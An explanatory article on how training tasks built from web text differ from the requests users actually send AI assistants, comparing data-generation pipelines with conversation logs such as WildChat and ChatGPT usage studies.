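# The mismatch between training tasks made from web text and what users ask AI assistants

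## What are web-derived tasks and logged requests?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its developer trains it further to reply helpfully to messages, using examples of requests with good responses. Developers can pay people to write these examples, but the web offers far more raw material, so many of them are web-derived tasks. A web-derived task is either an instruction and answer that someone extracted from web text, or an instruction that a model wrote to fit existing web text, which serves as the answer. A logged request is a message that a user sends to the finished assistant and that the operator or a researcher records. The two collections overlap but differ in what they contain and in what proportions, so an assistant trained on web-derived tasks has to handle a different mix of requests from its users.

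### From web text to public use

Developers first pre-train a model by feeding it an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusting it to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that models acquire the vast majority of their knowledge in this phase and that developers use most of their computing power for it. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, which is not the same as answering people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes asking GPT-3, an OpenAI model fresh from pre-training, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog. The model produced three more writing prompts.

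Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses, which teaches it to respond to requests. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that score well, for example with human raters. Developers then release the model to the public.

Models can see many web-derived tasks before instruction tuning officially begins. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as an intermediate phase that mixes ordinary pre-training text with more specialised material, often including text in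 instruction format. In Olmo 3, about 14% of the midtraining tokens are questions and answers that models wrote from Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and other web pages. Another 6% come from existing instruction-tuning collections.

The Olmo team tested each candidate dataset in a short training run, half on the new data and half on plain web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. They included the Reddit questions, which are multiple-choice, because these added about 3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. This is a sensible way to pick data for an exam, but it doesn't compare the data with what users ask.

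Patel and colleagues go further and combine the two phases, training models from scratch only on instructions and answers that they made from pre-training documents. Web-derived tasks are also used in separate instruction tuning. Some come from forums, where questions already have replies. Patel and colleagues also cite earlier work that took an existing document as the response and had a model write an instruction that could plausibly have produced it.

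### A page about sleep and a person who cannot

For example, a health website's page on sleep might include three points: caffeine stays in the body for hours, a bedroom should be dark and cool, and people should stop drinking coffee by early afternoon. A model told to write a task from this page might write: "How does afternoon coffee affect sleep, and when should a person stop drinking it?" The answer would be two sentences from the page, almost unchanged. The question is self-contained, meaning that someone who has never seen the page can understand it.

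Patel and colleagues note that the methods they compared with their own produced questions that make sense only beside the source document, such as "What club does Helen like?" Their pipeline pairs a question with a document only if the document can fill in the question's details and supply the answer. At least 80% of the answer's text must come from the document.

Suppose a user types, "3am again. third night. presenting at 9 and my head wont stop". The subject is still sleep, but the message contains no question, and the page's advice about afternoon coffee is no help at that hour. A good response might offer a few kind words and one thing to try in the next ten minutes, or it might ask whether the presentation is the real trouble. None of that is on the page. A generator that writes requests the page can answer is unlikely to produce this message, and the 80% rule would exclude it if it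 did.

### Request distributions

The request distribution of a dataset, or of a service over some period, is the relative frequency of each kind of request. For a request x, p_train(x) is the relative frequency of requests like x in the training data, and p_use(x) is their relative frequency among the messages people send. The training distribution is fixed, but p_use(x) changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time and that its user base is becoming more global, so any estimate of p_use(x) applies only to particular users at a particular time.

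In an early comparison of academic tasks with logged requests, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) took requests that customers had typed into the company's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and had contractors sort them by use. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Classification and question answering, which academic task collections favour because a program can score them, made up about 18%. The team then trained several versions of GPT-3. InstructGPT learned from contractors' demonstrations and rankings, while two other versions learned from FLAN and T0, collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached, on roughly a million examples each. On requests from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time.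 These figures overstate the benefit of the training data, since InstructGPT also had reinforcement learning and the other two did not. Against a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the demonstrations, which is a fairer comparison, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. The paper describes this as "slightly worse", though both models lost about seven in ten comparisons. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the requests, because the responses in the training sets also differed, and contractors, not customers, had written nearly nine in ten of the prompts behind the demonstrations.

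### Covariate shift

Statisticians call the simplest version of the problem covariate shift, where p_train(x) differs from p_use(x) but the standard for a good response to each x stays the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the idea to Shimodaira, who introduced it in 2000. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons. The pictures are different, but a cat should still be labeled a cat.

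An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an assistant responds well to 90% of clear factual questions and 40% of messages like the one sent at 3am. If a test has the same mix as the training data, 95% clear questions and 5% of the other sort, the assistant succeeds 87.5% of the time. If users instead send 60% clear questions and 40% of the other sort, the same assistant, judged by the same standard, succeeds 70% of the time.

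Formal treatments often require that every input that can occur in use can also occur in training, even if rarely, as in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023). The usual correction depends on this condition because it only reweights existing training examples. It multiplies the weight of each example by p_use(x)/p_train(x), so a kind of request ten times as common in use as in training counts ten times as much. Where p_train(x) is zero, there are no examples to reweight. If a collection of web-derived tasks contains no messages like the one at 3am, reweighting that collection will not produce any.

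It is reasonable to assume that the same standard applies to answers to the coffee question whether it comes from a dataset or a person. However, the responses in the training data may not meet that standard. In web-derived tasks, these responses are excerpts from pages or the correct letter in a multiple-choice question, and a person who asks about coffee may want one sentence where the page has four paragraphs. The training responses can therefore be unsuitable even when the requests match perfectly. This problem is separate from covariate shift, which concerns only the requests.

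### Why rare requests can still go well

In theory, a model need not do badly on inputs that were scarce in its training. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), which concerns medical prediction, restates Shimodaira's result that ordinary training without reweighting leads to optimal predictions if the model is correctly specified and has enough data. A model is correctly specified when some setting of its parameters captures the true relation between inputs and outputs. Problems arise when the model is too constrained to fit all inputs well.

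Fitting a line to points shows the difference. If the points lie on a curve and the model can only draw straight lines, the best line depends on where most of the points are, and it will be wrong elsewhere. A model that can draw the right curve will find it wherever the points cluster, as long as there are enough of them. But *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa, 2023) finds that a flexible type of model that still cannot represent the true relation exactly needs the reweighting to get the best approximation for the inputs met in use.

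Nobody knows how to tell whether a large language model is correctly specified for being helpful, so these results are a guide to what can happen, not a prediction. InstructGPT's results were mixed. Over 96% of its training requests were in English and very few involved code, yet it could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, though it sometimes replied in English. It did worse on requests with a false premise. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They suspect that the training set contained few such prompts. The evidence is thin because they chose the prompts to illustrate these behaviours and did not measure how often each occurred.

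All of these cases were scarce, so scarcity alone cannot explain why they came out differently. Pre-training is a likelier explanation. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could already handle code and other languages if the user prompted it carefully, so instruction tuning only had to make an existing ability easier to use. Something similar may hold for the person awake at 3am. The web is full of posts by people who cannot sleep, with replies from others who have had the same trouble. A model may have learned a decent manner from these posts and replies even if its instruction-tuning data contain nothing like them. Experiments could test whether it has.

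### Topic, kind of task and form

Web-derived tasks and logged requests can differ in at least three ways: topic, kind of task, and form. Topic is what a message is about, and kind of task is what the person wants done. Form covers the message's length, how much it leaves out, and whether it stands alone or comes in the middle of a conversation.

A request's topic, kind of task and form can each change without the others. "How does afternoon coffee affect running times, and when should a runner stop drinking it?" changes only the topic of the earlier coffee question. "Write a leaflet on coffee and sleep" keeps the topic but changes the kind of task. "coffee at 4, still up, is that why" keeps roughly the same topic and task but changes the form. A developer who matched the topics in a training set to those in a log could still end up with only tidy, complete, one-off questions.

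Published figures do not always separate a conversation's topic from what the user wants done. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" account for nearly 80%. But "Writing" is a task rather than a topic, and none of the three labels shows whether a conversation was about sleep or tax. Another paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and labels topic and intent separately.

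The intent labels also come from Chatterji and colleagues. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) defines "Asking" as seeking information or advice, "Doing" as requesting that the assistant perform a task, and "Expressing" as anything that does neither. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the shares as 49%, 40% and 11%. By these definitions the 3am message is Expressing, even though its sender probably wants help. The 11% also includes stray fragments and typing errors, so it doesn't show how common such messages are. To address this, the four-country study limits Expressing to the sharing of emotions, statements or reflections and puts the rest under "Other".

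Form is the hardest of the three to see in a table of categories. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant, classified one randomly chosen message per conversation but showed the classifier three others from the same conversation, because a message like "give me 10 more" can't be understood on its own. Such messages are common in conversations with several turns. About 41% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, have more than one turn (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Every example in Alpaca, a training set whose instructions a model wrote, and Dolly, whose instructions experts wrote, has exactly one turn.

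Whether real requests are shorter than training tasks depends on which training tasks are compared and on whether one uses the mean or the median. User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, against 20 in Alpaca and 110 in Dolly, but some very long messages pull the WildChat average up, and the standard deviation is above 1,600 tokens. In OpenAI's 2022 data, real requests were shorter: the median customer prompt had 67 tokens and the median contractor prompt 324, partly because contractors often included worked examples in theirs. A long request can also be incomplete, as when someone pastes in an entire report without saying what they want done with it.

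## Which requests can be made from a web page?

Many forum posts and online diaries resemble the 3am message, although the health website's page about sleep contains nothing like it. So the requests in a set of web-derived tasks depend on what the web contains and on the pipeline, the chain of programs and models that turns pages into tasks. The published pipelines discard or rewrite much of their input.

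### What web text contains

Most developers of large models start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the archive has no pages that require a login, which leaves out much of social media. Private messages, unfinished drafts and work files are also mostly missing, because people rarely publish them. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), which analysed more than 90 snapshots of the archive, found that home pages, news articles and blogs account for over 65% of documents. *Organize the Web* (2025) puts personal blogs at 22.9% of its web corpus and question-and-answer forums at 0.8%.

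Developers then filter the archive for quality, by different standards. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, compares two filters on one snapshot. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and the sites it picks most often include a dictionary and Britannica. DCLM was trained partly on popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its picks include 36,521 documents from LiveJournal, which hosts public diaries, and 5,499 from FanFiction.net, where amateurs post stories full of dialogue. *Organize the Web* also shows that FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of personal blogs to 16.2%, while DCLM raises it to 26.0% and more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums. The archive therefore contains pleas for help and conversations, and at least one well-known filter lets them through.

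### Taking questions that are already there

The most direct method is to find pages where someone has asked a question and someone has answered it. *CCQA* (2021) collected about 130 million such pairs, 55 million of them unique, using labels that some site owners put in a page's code to mark the question and the answer. The labelled pairs mostly exclude rhetorical and contextual questions. *CCQA* counts this as an advantage, but it is a loss for training an assistant, since users often ask questions that make sense only in context.

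Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, did without the labels and searched the archive for question-and-answer pages in three steps.

1. **Recall.** They gathered 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and 100,000 random web pages, and trained a small classifier to tell them apart. GPT-3.5 looked through the sites that the classifier found and marked about 50,000 as likely to contain instructions with answers. Yue and colleagues retrained the classifier on pages from those sites and ran it again. After GPT-4 had checked the sites from this second search, 18 million pages remained.
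2. **Extract.** A language model read each page and copied out any question with its answer, or returned nothing. Only 30% of the pages had any, and these gave about 5 million pairs.
3. **Refine.** Two models tidied the pairs and added missing steps to the answers. The final dataset has 10 million pairs, presumably because each model produced its own version of each pair.

Human annotators checked 50 of the refined pairs and found that 78% had improved and that the models had introduced false content into 10%. Yue and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes changed the original text's meaning.

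Many of the people who wrote these questions were teachers and examiners who already knew the answers. This was likely from the start, because the classifier in the recall step was trained on exam problems. One trained on posts from an insomnia forum would have found different pages. Exam questions were a sensible choice for the project, which aimed to improve reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and science. Yue and colleagues also trained models separately on the pairs from educational sites and the pairs from forums. Training on the educational pairs gave better results on four of five tests, including 58.0% against 51.0% on grade-school mathematics problems, and a slightly worse result on the fifth. They conclude that educational questions are of higher quality, but all five tests used exam-style questions, on which one would expect training with exam questions to help most.

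### Writing questions to fit a page

Most pages contain no question, so other pipelines have a model write one. *Dialog Inpainting* (Dai, Chaganty and colleagues, 2022) treated the sentences of an article as one side of a conversation and had a model guess what an imagined reader had said in between, producing 19 million dialogues. *DocTalk* (Lee, Bonab and colleagues, 2025) turned groups of related Wikipedia articles into 730,000 long conversations, because pre-training text is mostly continuous prose and assistants have to handle many turns. Both methods produce conversations in which someone is looking for information. Unlike a typical user, the imagined reader in *Dialog Inpainting* always says something that the article's next sentence answers.

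Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write tasks about a given passage, using existing datasets that pair passages with tasks, such as reading-comprehension tests. For each of 40 million web texts, the model then wrote about five instructions with responses, 200 million in all. GPT-4 checked 500 of the texts and judged 92.9% of the instructions relevant and 77.5% of the responses accurate. It also sorted the instructions into 49 kinds of task, but Cheng and colleagues took the list of kinds from an earlier collection of language tasks, so the count could not reveal kinds of request missing from that list.

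For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues split high-quality pages into segments and prompted a 12-billion-parameter model to write up to eight questions on each, in forms such as yes/no, multiple choice and comparison. They told the model to focus on "factual information, important knowledge, or concrete details". One of their sample questions is whether flossing is important even for someone who brushes twice a day. The same prompt could turn a LiveJournal entry about a break-up into questions about who moved out and in which month. This focus comes from a single line of the prompt. A developer could change that line to ask for what the diarist might have typed to an assistant that evening, without needing new web text.

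In all of these methods, the page supplies the answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, instead made the page part of the request for two-thirds of their data. A model generates a persona to go with the page, then writes a detailed request to rewrite the page or, about half the time, one part of it. The request and the page together form the instruction, and the model's rewritten text is the response. For the other third, the model predicts which instruction the page would answer, writes its own response, and then corrects that response using the page. Jiang and colleagues paid $38.57 in model fees for 100,000 examples.

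A pipeline can make editing requests from web pages, even though the web contains few of its users' drafts. These examples still differ from how people edit their own work with an assistant. A published page is usually finished, the request to rewrite it is detailed, and every example ends after one response. A person may instead paste in half a cover letter, write "make this better", and then object to the response.

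Jiang and colleagues report that their instructions are as diverse as the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. They compute diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs of instructions, and both sets score 0.93. But this measures only how much the items within each collection differ from one another, so two collections could get the same score without having any items in common.

### Filling templates taken from real requests

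Patel and colleagues tried to make synthetic requests more realistic by taking their wording from people. Their FineInstructions pipeline, published in January 2026, starts with more than 21 million queries from 20 sources. The largest are the question-and-answer network StackExchange, Reddit, and GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions. The sources also include two sets of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. The team filtered out harmful queries and any that overlapped with common tests, and turned about 18 million into templates.

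A large model turned about 50,000 of these queries into instruction templates by replacing their specific details with slots. Each slot briefly describes what belongs in it, as in "what effects does *a medical or psychological condition* have?" For each template, the model also described the kind of document that could fill the slots and answer the question. Patel and colleagues trained a much smaller model on these examples and used it to process all 18 million queries at lower cost.

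The next step matches templates to pages with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. Patel and colleagues trained theirs to place a page close to the descriptions of templates that it could serve. Since a single list would blur the parts of a long page together, their model makes six: one for the whole page and five for regions spaced along it. On a page of T tokens, region k has its centre at position c_k = kT/6, and the token at position t counts towards the region with a weight proportional to

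exp(−½ ((t − c_k) / 0.05T)²).

On a 1,200-token page, the regions are centred on tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and a token more than about 180 places from a centre hardly counts towards that region. A template can therefore match a detail near the bottom of a page that is mostly about something else. A template is a candidate only if its similarity to the page is at least 0.865. The pipeline then picks six candidates at random, weighted so that simple and complex templates appear about as often as in real chat logs.

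Another model fills the slots with material from the page and selects the passage that answers the question. It can reword the passage slightly or add a short opening, within the 80% rule, and it can return nothing if the template does not fit. To save computing, it writes only the first and last few words of a long excerpt, and a program copies in the rest. A model judge then scores each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means it addresses the question without irrelevant, vague or repetitive material. The pipeline keeps answers that score 4 or 5.

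This produced about 1.08 billion instructions with answers from the Nemotron-CC pages, roughly three per page. Models trained on them did better than models trained on Nemotron-CC's own questions. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, but only 4.3 million of the 18 million templates produced any. Patel and colleagues estimate that the number of templates in use grows with the number of pages to the power of 0.24, so doubling the number of templates in use would take about 18 times as many pages.

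### Which requests survive

Comparing the paper's list of sources with its output shows which kinds of query made it into the output. The listed counts add up to about 22.5 million, a million more than the total in the paper's text. The input shares below use the higher figure.

| Source of the query | Queries collected | Share of input | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 10.6 million | 47% | 1% or less |
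| Reddit | 7.47 million | 33% | 27% |
| GooAQ | 3.01 million | 13% | 50% |
| WildChat | 657,000 | 2.9% | 6% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 559,000 | 2.5% | 9% |

StackExchange supplied nearly half of the queries but almost none of the instructions, while the share of search questions nearly quadrupled. Early filtering cannot explain this. It removed about 4.5 million queries before matching began, but even if all of them came from StackExchange, StackExchange would still have supplied a third of the templates. In that case, the average GooAQ template produced at least 100 times as many instructions as the average StackExchange template.

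A selection effect would produce this pattern. Let q_in(t) be the share of request type t among the templates, and let a(t) be the chance that a document can both fill and answer a request of that type. Then the share of type t in the output is

q_out(t) ∝ q_in(t) × a(t).

In other words, multiply each type's share by its chance of acceptance, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

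Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the templates are factual questions, 40% ask for help editing the user's own text and 20% are personal. Documents can fill and answer 50% of the factual questions, 5% of the editing requests and 10% of the personal ones. Out of every 100 templates, that leaves 20 factual questions, 2 editing requests and 2 personal requests. The output is then about 83% factual, 8% editing and 8% personal, which is very different from what people asked for, even though every template came from a real person.

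The developer could correct for this by changing the proportions of the input templates. In this example, they would have to be about 7% factual, 74% editing and 19% personal to restore the original mix. Like reweighting a training set, this doesn't help where a(t) is zero. It also doesn't correct for selection within each type. "How do I shorten a cover letter?" and "shorten this, it's due at 5" are both about editing, but a web page can answer only the first. A developer who got editing back to 40% could end up with many general questions about how to edit.

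The figures for FineInstructions are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Patel and colleagues say that complex templates are hard to match and fill. StackExchange questions often include the poster's own code or error message, which another page is unlikely to contain, and only 0.25% of the finished instructions concern code. A search question with one slot can fit thousands of pages. However, the team's sampling weights also changed the mix by favouring templates as complex as those in the chat logs, which may partly explain why WildChat and LMSYS-Chat together rose from about 5% of the input to 15% of the output. The published figures do not separate the effects of the documents, the weights and the judge.

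The increase for chat logs also gives little indication of which of their messages remained. A model classified only 6.4% of the instructions as tasks, such as writing a critique, and the rest as questions that call for knowledge. Even if every one of those tasks came from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat, more than half of the instructions built on chat templates would still be knowledge questions.

### Inventing a user and a motive

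In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a request needs both a subject and a person with a reason to make it. Their method, attributed grounding, has a model invent the person and the reason for each document.

To get good examples to guide the model, Zhu and colleagues collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. Cleaning and removing near-duplicates left 690,000, and they kept only the user's opening message from each. A model judge then gave each message one point for each of seven qualities it had: asking for a specific output, covering a particular domain, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, a need for technical accuracy, and relevance to the real world. They kept the 29,000 messages that scored all seven points. For each one, they used the top Google result for its key concepts as the document,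 and asked a model to imagine who might have sent the message and why.

This involves a lot of guessing. In one example the team wrote to guide the model, a user asks for help turning $100 into as much money as possible without breaking the law. The accompanying scene describes the user as a high-school student who wants money for hobbies, but a pensioner could just as easily have made the same request.

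Zhu and colleagues reversed this process to make new requests, starting from a web page. They gave a smaller model the page and some of the finished examples, and the model generated a user with a motive, then wrote a request as that user. For a page about genetic tests on thyroid samples, the user was a medical researcher developing a diagnostic tool. The researcher's question is about 50 words long and mentions the current test's false-negative rate.

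The page now only has to suggest a situation, and the request can go beyond what the page says. Given the page about sleep, a model could imagine someone lying awake before a presentation and write something close to the 3am message. The filter makes this less likely, because Zhu and colleagues score the new requests on the same seven qualities and discard any that score below 3. They regard specificity, problem-solving and technical accuracy as basic requirements because instructions without them "tend to be unclear or ambiguous". But an assistant has to deal with unclear and ambiguous requests when people write in a hurry, so a training set without them omits some of what users ask.

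The cut removes only the 0.8% or so of generated requests that score below 3, though, and 45% get full marks. Far more selection happens earlier, when the team chooses its examples. It keeps 29,000 of the 690,000 messages people wrote and rejects about 96%. The 3am message asks for no specific output and needs no technical accuracy, so it could score five at most and could not have been one of the examples. A model given only full-score requests will seldom write a vague one, so the final filter has little to remove. The team also fills the final set of one million with the highest-scoring requests on each topic, which makes vague requests even rarer.

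### Pleas that become factual questions

Patel and colleagues print an example in which the pipeline turned a page containing a personal message into a general question. The page comes from a mailing list for people who use insulin pumps. Jill, who has diabetes and has just had a cavity, has been advised to floss more. Another member, Spot, has told her that the dentist is right and listed the effects of diabetes on the teeth and gums. Jill replies that she knows all this, already flosses daily and has a busy life, and that if her teeth fall out when she is 80, the others can say they told her so. From this page the pipeline produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer is Spot's list of dental problems, which Jill had objected to being told.

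Jill's message was a real person's complaint, but the template and the excerpt rule reduced it to a request for facts. A different pipeline could have kept her message as the request and had a model write a considerate response, as developers already make coding tasks from the problems that people report on GitHub. A request also doesn't have to be answerable from the page. *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation* (2024) describes a prompt that has a model imagine a paragraph missing from a set of documents and ask a question that can't be answered from them. When a follow-up question is of this kind, the assistant has to say that the answer isn't in the documents.

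A pipeline that starts from public web pages cannot collect the spreadsheets users upload or their unshared drafts, though a model can invent substitutes for both. Public pages also don't record how often people ask an assistant for each kind of help, so even a pipeline that could write every kind of request convincingly would need that information from another source to get the proportions right.

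## What do conversation logs show about real requests?

Conversation logs record how often people ask an assistant for each kind of help. The messages can be rough. One user of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, wrote only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Another asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked in the next message for a web page that calculates how to split a bill. Zhao and colleagues, who built WildChat, also found people switching languages within a request. But a log covers only what the users of a particular service chose to ask it.

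### Three public collections

Researchers outside the AI companies often use WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareGPT, which attracted different people for different reasons.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues hosted two free chatbots from April 2023, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Visitors did not need an account, but they had to accept terms and then confirm that the researchers could publish their data. In just over a year, the researchers collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. The free chatbots suited people who wanted ChatGPT but could not get it or would not pay for it. Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time, account for 30% of the addresses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many visitors worked in IT, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face,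 and that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that requires registration.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from a free website that offered 25 models between April and August 2023. Zheng and colleagues report that most questions concerned coding and software. Visitors could talk to one model, choose two to compare, or compare two anonymous ones in Chatbot Arena, whose public rankings gave people a reason to come back. People who visit to compare models may ask things they already know, and the log may contain questions copied from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests. Two of the 20 topic groups contained many near-identical messages that scripts may have sent. The topic analysis also left out messages under 32 characters, so a request like "give me 10 more" would not have been counted.

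ShareGPT was a website and browser extension that people used to publish their ChatGPT conversations. Every conversation in it is one that somebody thought worth showing to others. Zhao and colleagues compared the three collections, using OpenAI's moderation tool to flag sexual, violent, hateful and similar messages:

| Collection | Conversations | Turns per conversation | Turns in English | User turns flagged |
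|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 2.5 | 53% | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 78% | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 3.5 | 92% | 0.16% |

The tool flagged user messages in WildChat nearly 40 times as often as in ShareGPT. A likely reason is that people were too embarrassed to publish links to conversations such as sexual role-play on ShareGPT, but the collections also differ in their users and dates.

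### What the providers count

A company that runs an assistant can sample its own traffic instead of waiting for volunteers. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the news summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Computer programming accounted for 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Requests to edit or critique text the user supplied made up 10.6% of all messages, and these are among the hardest requests to generate from a web page.

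This is a much better estimate of what ChatGPT's users ask than any public log can give, but it has limits. The sample leaves out teenagers, logged-out visitors, and business and education accounts. Each message gets only one topic label. A request for help with an email to an ex-husband counts as writing or as relationships but not both, so the 1.9% does not include every message about someone's personal life. Models sorted the messages, and the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* warns that they can make mistakes with nuanced or multilingual conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the ChatGPT messages, so they checked the classifiers against human judgements of messages from WildChat, whose users differ from ChatGPT's.

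The low figure for programming partly reflects where programmers go for help. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says the data therefore probably understates technical use. *What ChatGPT Users Want* mentions Anthropic's third Economic Index, which found that people use Claude models overwhelmingly for computational and mathematical tasks. A developer who assumed that programming makes up 4.2% of requests to every assistant would underestimate how often Claude's users ask for it.

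### How WildChat differs from ordinary use

Published percentages can differ because of the classifiers as well as the users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) avoided this problem by applying one classifier to both WildChat and Bing Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine. The table gives shares of conversations for each service's least active users, those who appeared on ten days or fewer.

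| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Food and drink | 2.6% | 0.9% |

WildChat's users ask for stories and code much more often than Copilot's users do, and ask about boilers, recipes and holidays much less often. Copilot's most active users are the closest match. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between WildChat's topics and Copilot's was 0.28 for Copilot's least active users and 0.19 for its most active. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, since people reach it through a search engine. In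 the first ten days of the study, 62% of Copilot conversations were simple factual lookups and another 5% came from people trying to reach a particular website.

The measured shares depend heavily on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues ran a different one on 1,000 WildChat conversations and put "assisting or creative writing" at 61.9% and coding at 6.7%. Their writing category is broader than Hicke and Tomlinson's, and the two samples cover different periods, so both pairs of figures could be right. The comparison with Copilot gives reason to doubt that WildChat and ChatGPT get similar shares of programming requests, although setting Zhao and colleagues' 6.7% beside ChatGPT's 4.2% would suggest that they do.

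Programs sent many of the messages in later versions of WildChat. A release of 4.8 million conversations runs to July 2025 and has huge spikes in daily traffic after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templates, which they define as openings of 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations, and found them in 39% of the dataset. The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, is an instruction to play an AI called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. Another is a request to decide whether a text is a job advertisement. Two of the most common are requests for the kind of material that developers train models on, and one of these is for three questions with answers about a supplied passage. The log therefore includes tens of thousands of requests for synthetic training data, much like the web-derived tasks that researchers compare with it.

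Researchers have dealt with the templates in different ways. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to investigate unexpected model behaviour. They kept at most five prompts from any group with the same first 100 characters, and removed transcripts shorter than 400 characters because these rarely give an investigator much to explain. The length filter suits their purpose, but it would exclude the 3am message if its sender wrote nothing else.

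A few people can dominate a log even without automation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found that 10.8% of WildChat's English prompts of 20 words or more ask for a story. In a hand check of 100 prompts, their classifier missed no story requests, but 22% of the prompts it labelled as such were not story requests, so the true share may be nearer 8%. They judged 43.5% of the story requests to be sexually or otherwise explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole.

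Many of these requests are earlier prompts sent again with a different character, plot or fictional universe, nearly always in a new conversation. Going by Deshmukh and colleagues' counts, about three-quarters of the 275,635 story requests closely match at least one other, and an estimated 2,604 users sent these matching requests. The estimate is rough because one person can appear under several internet addresses and several people can copy the same prompt.

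Story-writing therefore makes up a large share of WildChat's messages, but a much smaller share of its users ask for it. Counting messages shows how much of an assistant's work each task will take up, but to see how many people a weakness would affect, a developer has to count users. A developer who draws training examples at random from WildChat is weighting tasks by message count, perhaps without realizing it.

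### Do people adapt to the assistant?

Logged requests also depend on what people expect from the assistant. Suppose 100 people want help with a cover letter and 100 others want someone to talk to at 3am. If 50 from the first group and 5 from the second turn to an assistant, its log will contain ten times as many requests for cover letters as for conversation, although the two needs are equally common. Some of the other 95 who wanted to talk may have tried an assistant before, received sleep advice instead, and not gone back, so the log doesn't show that they still want someone to talk to.

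The product affects what people ask. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia use, which includes making and analysing images, rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. This use had been growing all year, so the tool may not explain the whole rise, but people almost certainly wanted images before it was released. WildChat's users could enter only text, so they could ask about a spreadsheet only by pasting in its contents or describing them.

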